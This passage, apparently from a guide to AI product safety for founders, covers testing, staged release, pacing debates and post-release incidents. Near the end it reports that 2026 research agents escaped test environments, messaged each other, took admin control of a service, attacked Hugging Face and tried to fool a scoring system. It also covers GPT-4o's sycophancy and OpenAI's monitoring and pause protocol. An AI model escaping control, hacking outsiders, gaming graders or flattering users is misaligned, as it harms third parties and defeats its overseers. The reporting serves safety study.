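Product managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that their superiors set. In the survey, people whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing red teaming. The difference in likelihood is smaller. If 4% of people without a policy did red teaming, about 37% of people with one would, or roughly nine times the share. That would still be a large difference, but the policies may not have caused it, because a company with the money and staff for red teaming is also more likely to have written a policy. Smith and colleagues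 did not measure whether any of these practices reduced harm.

### What a team of five can do

The tutoring company should start with permissions, because they take little work and the case for them doesn't depend on surveys. The tutor should be able to read the gradebook but not change it. Engineers can test new features on a copy with invented pupils, and practise restoring a backup before they need one. All of this might take a few days. Technical barriers can fail, as OpenAI and Anthropic found in the summer of 2026 when their agents got out of supposedly secure environments, but a tutor that has no means of changing marks is still much safer than one that has only been told not to.

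The company can also save a set of test conversations and rerun them whenever it changes the instructions or the developer changes the model. Five people can read 300 answers in two hours each, at two minutes per answer. If none of the answers fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the test questions are varied and resemble what pupils write. That limit is far too weak for a rare disaster, but the test is good enough to catch an update that has made the tutor give away answers. The set should include some long, unhappy conversations, which neither company would otherwise test.

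Ordinary engineering habits help here. The Finnish developers had no special method for ethics, but they could trace who had decided what through their documentation and records of code changes. If the tutoring company records the model version and instructions beside each test result, it can work out why the tutor's behaviour changed much faster. It can also ask the model's developer how much notice it gives of updates and whether it tested the model with children. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents said they asked about a model's data or limitations.

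A narrower product needs less testing. Hopkins and Booth interviewed people at two language-learning startups whose users expected the products to translate as well as Google. Neither startup could afford to match Google, so both limited what their products did, which may have made some users less interested. The maths tutor could drop open-ended chat and offer only help with set exercises. That would remove many ways to fail, but the pupil could still type her message into the answer box, and the company would still need to make sure an adult saw it.

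The evidence for written policies is weaker. The survey by Bessen and colleagues suggests that a startup can have principles for years without giving up a sale for them. A useful policy for this company would fit on a page and name the person who can stop a release and the test results that would require stopping it. If a founder writes "we will not launch if the tutor ignores a pupil in distress," launching anyway would at least be embarrassing.

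Free software for testing bias can mislead people who don't understand it. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. A small team is better off with a few tests that it can explain to a teacher.

Teachers would also make good testers, but outside experts are expensive. Deng and colleagues cite companies that tried to involve such experts and failed because of a lack of money or bad timing. A school considering buying the tutor might lend a teacher for an afternoon. The school's questions could also help, since the review found that teams did more of this work once customers showed they wanted it.

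Model developers could supply the missing evidence on whether an inexpensive set of tests prevents harm, which no survey of product managers can provide. A developer with thousands of small customers could give a random half of them ready-made tests for their kind of product, then compare how often things went wrong in each group. The developer would need the startups' consent and their incident reports.

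## Releasing in stages, delaying and holding back

Even good tests miss some faults, so a founder also has to decide how many people will be using the product when those faults appear. In a *staged release*, a company gives a product to a few users first and widens access step by step. It can also hold back a finished model for a while or delay training the next one.

### From internal use to open weights

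The company with the medicine chatbot could start by releasing it to its own staff. They will spot clumsy answers and can switch the chatbot off at once, but ten healthy adults rarely write like the frightened parent of a sick child. Internal testing used to put little at risk beyond the company's own property. This is no longer true for agents, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them internally.

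The company could then invite fifty pharmacists as trusted testers. They know the product is unfinished and can recognise a wrong dose, and the company can withdraw their access in minutes. But pharmacists ask clear questions and won't act on a bad answer, so testing with them reveals little about what happens when a parent gets a bad answer.

A waiting list lets a company control how quickly ordinary customers get access. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations, and the company takes two weeks to find and repair the fault. In those two weeks the chatbot will give about 140 dangerous answers at 100,000 conversations a day, but only one or two at 1,000 a day. The smaller launch also makes the fault harder to find. After a week at 1,000 conversations a day, there is still an even chance that no dangerous answer has appeared, so a founder who ends the waiting list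 after a week without one has learned little about whether the product is safe. It takes a month to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

The company learns the most when anyone can pay for access through its servers, because it sees every kind of customer. It can still add a filter, cut off an abuser or restore an earlier version for everyone at once. But it can't undo harm already done, and people who never signed up now bear some of the risk.

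The last step is to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computer. Outsiders can then study and improve the model, and no supplier can change it without their knowledge. But the developer no longer sees how people use it and can't take it back. Even weights shared only with a small group can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum.

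### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI tried releasing a model's weights in stages. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

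OpenAI used the nine months fairly well. Researchers at Cornell tested how credible people found the model's writing, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Either the danger was small or the misuse was hard to detect, since forged product reviews aren't labeled with the program that wrote them.

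OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model could work only until someone else built an equivalent. In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced it was withholding the model, two graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For GPT-3, its next model, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through its own servers, with a waiting list until November 2021.

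### Altman's case for releasing early

Sam Altman explained the reasoning behind iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 post. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He argued that a gradual transition to such systems is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to experience the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and write rules. They can also work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". A company that built in secret and released everything at the end would have to get its safeguards right the first time. Altman thought a quick cycle of releasing, learning and correcting was more likely to succeed.

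He also argued that starting earlier could make progress smoother, because if developers wait for years while chips accumulate, somebody may later use all of them at once and make a sudden leap. This argument is less persuasive for a company that is paying for huge new data centres, since those add to the supply of chips.

The argument that a company learns from releasing a product depends on the company finding out about the harm. It may never hear from a user's classmate who is shown in a fake nude image, or from a lonely user who enjoys the product that is isolating him.

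Releasing in stages also depends on the harm being small enough to recover from. OpenAI can replace a model in an afternoon, but that won't bring back someone who has taken a fatal dose. Altman partly accepted this. He wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift as systems grew more powerful, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. He didn't say what evidence would show such a shift.

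Finally, the company has to act on what it learns before it releases something more dangerous. OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in September 2026, which left it little time to study one before launching the next. Releases also make competitors hurry. Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Since then, society has had much less time to adapt between models than Altman's gradual transition seems to require.

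### Stable Diffusion and the case for open release

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, objected to keeping models private because he thought a few companies should not control such a powerful technology and decide what everybody else could make with it. On 22 August 2022, less than two weeks after giving researchers access, his company publicly released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator developed with academic researchers and the startup Runway. The model could run on an ordinary gaming computer. At the time, OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2, still had a waiting list.

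Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images and a licence that banned harmful uses, but users could switch off the filter by editing a little code. Mostaque told *The Verge* that people were responsible for using the technology ethically and legally, and that bad uses would be a very small share of the total. He may well have been right about the share, but it is a poor measure of the damage, because a very small share of hundreds of millions of images is still a great many, and the people in them gave no consent.

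That November Stability released version 2, which it had trained on data with most explicit images filtered out. Many users complained and kept using the earlier versions. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that people had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images to a single dark-web forum in one month. It judged that nearly 3,000 of them broke British law. Offenders favoured open models such as Stable Diffusion, which they could run offline and adapt with photographs of real children.

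That December the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, the public collection of image links used to train the early versions, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway, which had published that version, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. By then people had copied it onto many computers and built thousands of other models from it. Mostaque had resigned as chief executive of Stability AI that March.

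The Stanford finding is also one of the better arguments for openness, because outsiders could check the training data only because it was public. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for DALL-E 2. But the release of the weights made the problem impossible to fix, and a developer can publish a description of its data, or let independent researchers inspect it, without releasing the weights.

### Sutskever's plan to sell nothing first

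Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had voted to remove Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. He told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors had given the company about $3bn by April 2025, so at least one famous founder could raise a lot of money without having any users.

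A company with no product has no launch date to meet and can't harm customers, but it also can't learn from them. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He pointed out that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer because people used them, found faults and fixed them, and he doubted that engineers had ever made anything much safer just by thinking about it. He also thought people wouldn't grasp what powerful AI meant until they saw it.

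This is close to Altman's argument. Sutskever did not give up on going straight to superintelligence and still saw value in staying out of the daily competition for customers. But he said any plan would have to include a gradual release, and that long timelines might also be a practical reason to sell something sooner.

### The Claude that Anthropic kept back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the industry by showing what such models could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic opened access to Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

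Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude is one of the few cases in which a founder gave up an obvious commercial opportunity and the public later found out roughly what it was worth. ChatGPT made OpenAI a household name, and Claude might have done the same for Anthropic first. Dario Amodei later told *Time* he suspected that waiting had been the right decision, but not a clear-cut one. The race began anyway, a few months later than it might have, and Anthropic joined it. The delay did give the company's researchers a few months to study an advanced model before millions of people were using anything like it.

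### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

By 2026 some of the most important delays came earlier, during training. On 7 August OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, which it defines as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Because OpenAI could not rule this out, it slowed Astra's development and added testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

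Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirmed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often with tools and the ability to run code, and a scoring system rewards success. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

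The statement also gives some idea of how much delay and computing power the precautions involve. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume, and many kinds were still waiting in mid-August. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it raises a top-level alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

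OpenAI paused at an awkward time. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, cited reports that investors were disappointed with second-quarter revenue growth of 18%, well behind Anthropic's, while the operating loss had widened from $9.3bn to $12.3bn. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect later ones. Some readers suspected marketing, or thought a company could use "safety" to explain a training run that had gone badly, which outsiders would struggle to distinguish from a real safety pause.

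OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within about a month of the first warning, so the pause did not delay that model for long. The extra security did not stop another internal research model from escaping a restricted training environment on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Both pauses cost the company money, but both came after a model had escaped.

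### Amodei's essays on slowing down

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for all the leading companies to slow down. He was worried that since about the summer AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. He was also worried by the Hugging Face attack, because he thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, with no worse aims but more capability, might be able to take over much of the internet.

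Amodei had thought the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers could now use a pause to study why. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

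He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with proposals for legislation and some actions that Anthropic was taking alone. The company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the time was mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that no incident had prompted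 the delay.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though it can still use them internally and release them to selected customers. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company is in effect treating internal use as a stage of release with its own risk.

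Amodei still opposes stopping AI development entirely. He argues that a halt is infeasible, that it would deny people great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He also thinks developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Why six weeks might buy only two or three days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after the essay, gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The project's model suggested that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The project favors delay and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), wants the world to put off superintelligence until 2040. But it welcomed Anthropic's decision,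 and the reasoning behind its estimate is easy to follow.

Anthropic delayed one training run and continued the rest of its research. Its staff can still use the models they already have to help them invent better training methods, run small experiments and improve existing models. When the big run starts in January, it can use whatever they have discovered by then. The main loss is that researchers get the new model's help later. If, for illustration, it would have made them 6% faster, they would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

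The 14-day wait delays progress more, because it happens again with every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. They got 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for the 60-day wait that Amodei suggested as a starting point for legislation. The delays are limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

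These figures could be wrong by a lot, because they come from forecasts with wide ranges and nobody has yet seen AI fully automate AI research. But whatever the exact numbers are, delaying one part of the work has little effect if everything else carries on.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate.

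### What else a delay can achieve

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, while Lifland was considering how much later dangerous AI would arrive. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would risk half its lead, even if dangerous AI arrived only three days later. The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to risk its lead for safety than of how much time the world has gained.

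Six weeks may also be enough for some jobs. Security work needs to be finished before a theft, because a company can't recall stolen model weights, just as Stability couldn't recall Stable Diffusion after releasing it. Engineers can fix a known weakness in six weeks, though they are unlikely to solve alignment. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly because it gives a company practice at delaying, since one that has never held back a model from its own researchers may find it hard to begin in an emergency.

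The delay might also influence competitors. Amodei writes that when new employees say they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting method but objects to the larger strategy, because other companies will copy Anthropic only if it stays near the front, which also pushes them to build faster. He thinks even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, which would make a race towards it a poor reason to speed up.

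All of this depends on the delay being real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are better placed to check, if they can see the original training schedule and are free to publish what they find. Anthropic could also make the next delay easier to verify by announcing it before it starts.

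### Whether competitors will slow down too

*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both backed calls to slow down that September. This was a change of emphasis for Altman. OpenAI had earlier placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future" in its reply to an open letter from employees of the leading laboratories, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails after the November essay. Musk had already signed the 2023 letter asking every laboratory to pause for six months, and he started xAI that same year.

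The usual objection to a joint slowdown is that China would catch up. Parrack argues that the United States could slow research and still run far more AI than China, because its important advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of only a few months. Lifland is less optimistic about the United States slowing down alone. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

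The companies also need a limit they can all measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one based on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could better understand and monitor their models' behaviour. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's scores over time, information that laboratories rarely publish.

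Kaplan warned that the score doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so a company could keep to the limit and still make its models much more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being more dangerous than models that broke it.

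## Finding harm after release and responding to it

Some faults reach users however long a founder delays release, so companies rely on *post-release monitoring*, which means watching use, complaints and incidents after launch to find harm that testing missed. When a possible problem appears, someone investigates it, and the company decides whether to repair the product, limit it or withdraw it. The company also has to tell users and sometimes regulators what happened. Any of these steps can fail even when the others go well. The robotaxi company Cruise knew within hours that one of its cars had dragged a woman along a road, but it gave regulators an incomplete account, and the accident became a scandal as a result.

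### How a company finds out

Complaints are easy to collect, but they come late. To complain about the medicine chatbot, a parent has to notice that the dose was wrong, connect the mistake to the chatbot and find time to write. The chatbot gives about ten dangerous answers a day at 100,000 daily conversations. If one in 200 people who get such an answer writes to the company, the first complaint will take 20 days to arrive on average, after about 200 dangerous answers.

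An automated monitor is faster, but it produces too many false alarms. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Each day it will raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and a pharmacist who spends three minutes on each would need 50 hours to review one day's alarms. The founder will probably make the filter less sensitive or have staff read only a sample, and either way will miss more of the dangerous answers.

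Even when a report of harm is accurate, the person who receives it may not recognise what it means. A support agent who reads "your bot told me to double the dose" may apologise, refund the subscription and close the ticket. A small company can avoid this at little expense by naming one person who must see any report of injury the same day and who has the authority to switch features off.

Investigations often fail because nobody can reproduce the fault. An engineer needs the conversation, the model version and the instructions in force at the time, and a company that deletes conversations quickly to protect privacy may have none of them. Engineers can also miss a fault because a chatbot's answers vary at random. If the chatbot fails once in 50 tries on a question, an engineer who asks it three times has a 94% chance of seeing three good answers, and may conclude that the customer was mistaken.

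### Repairing, restricting, rolling back or withdrawing

The quickest repair is a patch, such as a new instruction to the model or a new filter. It can go out within an hour, but it often catches only the wording that somebody reported. The company can also restrict the product, for instance by making it refuse all questions about children's medicine doses until the company understands the fault. That protects more people, but it also frustrates parents who were getting correct answers.

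A *rollback* replaces a released version with an earlier one because of a fault. Its advantage is that the company doesn't have to understand the fault first. But it works only if someone has kept the earlier version in working order, and it also restores that version's faults. A startup that rents its model from a developer can restore its own earlier instructions in minutes, but it can't restore a model that the developer has changed or retired. Rolling back an agent also doesn't undo the emails it has sent or the payments it has made.

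Withdrawing the product is the most complete remedy, but founders tend to leave it until last because it costs the most. They also tend to forget the people who used the faulty version. Fixing a medicine chatbot doesn't help a parent who wrote down the wrong dose last week. American carmakers have to notify owners when they recall a car, but a chatbot company that corrects a dangerous answer usually doesn't tell the people who received it.

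### When time spent counts as success

All of this assumes that the company sees the signal as bad news. Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users who average 30 minutes a day, and an update makes the companion more flattering. After the update, 99,000 users spend one more minute a day on the app, while the other 1,000, who are lonely, go from one hour a day to four. Average use rises by about 2.8 minutes, or 9%, which most product teams would welcome, but nearly two-thirds of the increase comes from the 1% of users whom the update may be harming.

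The company could see this harm if it looked at its heaviest users separately, or asked people after a month whether they were glad they had spent the time, but a founder who has just shown investors 9% growth has little reason to check. Thumbs-up ratings have a similar weakness, because people give them right after an answer, before they know whether acting on it was a good idea.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

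On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that it endorsed harmful statements, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own post-mortem, reports that it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

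OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the score for each answer combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

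OpenAI then ran automated tests of the new version's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while, but its launch checks did not include a test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model, rather than harm the model could do to a trusting user by agreeing with him.

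OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well to it, despite a few people's unease. The company later called the decision "the wrong call". Training had taught the model to win users' approval, and the A/B test then measured that approval, so the good numbers came from the same kind of evidence that had caused the problem.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would have measured the same thing in more people. A startup also has few users, which makes rare harms hard to detect. If an update doubles the rate of dangerous answers from one in 10,000 conversations to two, a company needs about 235,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

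OpenAI watched early use of the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Altman posted that day that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the launch began. The quick response was partly luck, because flattery is easy to recognise and funny to share, and users had been posting screenshots all weekend. A model that was subtly too agreeable about medication might have stayed in use for months. Lawsuits over ChatGPT allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy harmed people outside that week.

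OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on Tuesday, and a longer post-mortem followed on Friday. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) called the first relatively thin and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The post-mortem is unusually frank about the decision itself, where many companies would have blamed the training and left out the testers.

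In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised that faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unhealthy personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to human testers' opinions, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It would also announce small updates, which it had not done this time because it expected the change to be subtle. Outsiders can't easily check a promise like this until keeping it requires a sacrifice. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after the model did badly on honesty tests, which suggests that the company has kept at least part of its promise.

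### Musk and Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X let users ask Grok to edit any picture posted there. Within days, people were using public replies to tell it to put women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

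xAI did not need a monitoring system to learn about this, because the requests and images were appearing on its owner's own network. It had also had a warning. In August 2025 *The Verge* reported that Grok's video tool had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke and replied to some of the pictures with laughing emojis. On 3 January 2026 he put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered it free. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned making unlawful images into a premium service. X announced only on 14 January that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from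 using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new limits found that it still sometimes sexualised pictures of people even when told they had not consented.

X could have stopped most of this on the first day by switching off a feature that was about a week old. Grok made more than 1.6 million sexualised images in the six days between Musk's warning and the first restriction, based on the average rate in the center's estimate. Because Musk controlled the company, he could have ordered a shutdown without anyone else's agreement, but the response also had to wait until he took the problem seriously.

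### Kuyda and the change to Replika

Acting quickly can also hurt people, as Eugenia Kuyda learned with Replika, a companion chatbot her company, Luka, launched in 2017. Many users treated their Replika as a romantic partner, and the company had advertised it with sexual images. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, users found that their companions refused erotic conversation.

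Kuyda had good reasons to restrict sexual chat in an app that barely checked ages. But the change came without notice, and some users had talked to the same companion every day for years. Users wrote that their partner had become cold or had been replaced by a stranger. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. Researchers led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School later studied users' posts and found reactions like those of people who lose a partner, including mourning.

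In late March Kuyda let only users who had signed up before 1 February go back to the 30 January version. She acknowledged that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful". In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5m, partly because the company still had no adequate age checks.

The rollback was humane to existing customers, but it also kept their subscriptions, so it doesn't show which consideration mattered more. The founder's mistake was to assume that a safety restriction needed no safety testing. Like a new release, removing a feature creates new risks for users attached to a companion. Character.AI announced in advance the date in November 2025 when it would bar minors from open-ended chat, and it reduced their chat time before then. OpenAI had been less careful that August, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 overnight. It restored the old model to paying users within days because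 so many of them missed it.

### Braidwood and the end of Yara AI

In November 2025, Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI, which offered a chatbot for emotional support, although the chatbot was not known to have injured anyone. He had founded the company with Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist. Braidwood wrote that AI could be wonderful for everyday stress or poor sleep, but became dangerous when someone in crisis or with deep trauma reached out. The company had tried to separate these two groups, supporting the first and directing the second to human help. He told Fortune that language models were not very good at observing people over time, which is how a therapist notices that someone is getting worse.

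Yara had spent less than $1m, had users in the low thousands and had run out of cash in July, so Braidwood was not giving up a thriving business. But he also said he had held back from pitching to an interested investor because of his doubts about safety. A founder with ten months of cash and a hundred thousand subscribers would have found it much harder to reach the same conclusion.

It is also unclear how much closing Yara protected its users. They could move to ChatGPT, which wasn't designed for therapy, or to a less cautious competitor. Braidwood's best defence is that he could answer only for his own product. If a company can't identify the users a restriction most needs to protect, withdrawing the product may be the only honest option.

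### Vogt and the Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, as it was supposed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

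Cruise, which Kyle Vogt had co-founded and still ran, knew about the dragging by the next morning. More than 100 employees had heard of it before the company met regulators that day, according to a later review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In those meetings Cruise staff played a video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. Reporters saw a version that ended before the taxi pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the pullover from another agency, and it received the full video on 13 October.

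On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled the software in 950 of them. Vogt resigned on 19 November, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and about a quarter of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It found that they had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the original collision. They were right about that collision, but this seems to have led them to overlook the part of the accident their own software caused. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and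 agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal to avoid prosecution. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxis the next month.

The software fault was serious but repairable, and a human driver had caused the first impact. If the company had described the dragging at the start of the first meeting, it might still have lost its permits for a while, but it would have had a much better chance of getting them back.

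### When models attacked real companies during tests

The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while companies were testing models, but they raised the same questions as a fault in a released product. The people harmed were outsiders who had never agreed to take part in the tests.

OpenAI received its first warnings weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents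 found another way out the next day.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July. The monitoring had raised alerts at least twice before the attack, but the alerts did not lead to a decision because the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the messages between the agents meant.

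OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the attack and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI (2026) said its new controls slowed its research. The same response led to the August pause in training and the new monitoring. The company also put incident response under one central process, which addresses the failure of 27 June most directly.

OpenAI became more open under pressure. Fortune (2026) observed that, as of 24 July, OpenAI had still not explained how its own controls might have failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the victim's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August and let METR and the research group Redwood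 Research read about 1,300 transcripts for an independent report. OpenAI had first said the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the scoring system into accepting them.

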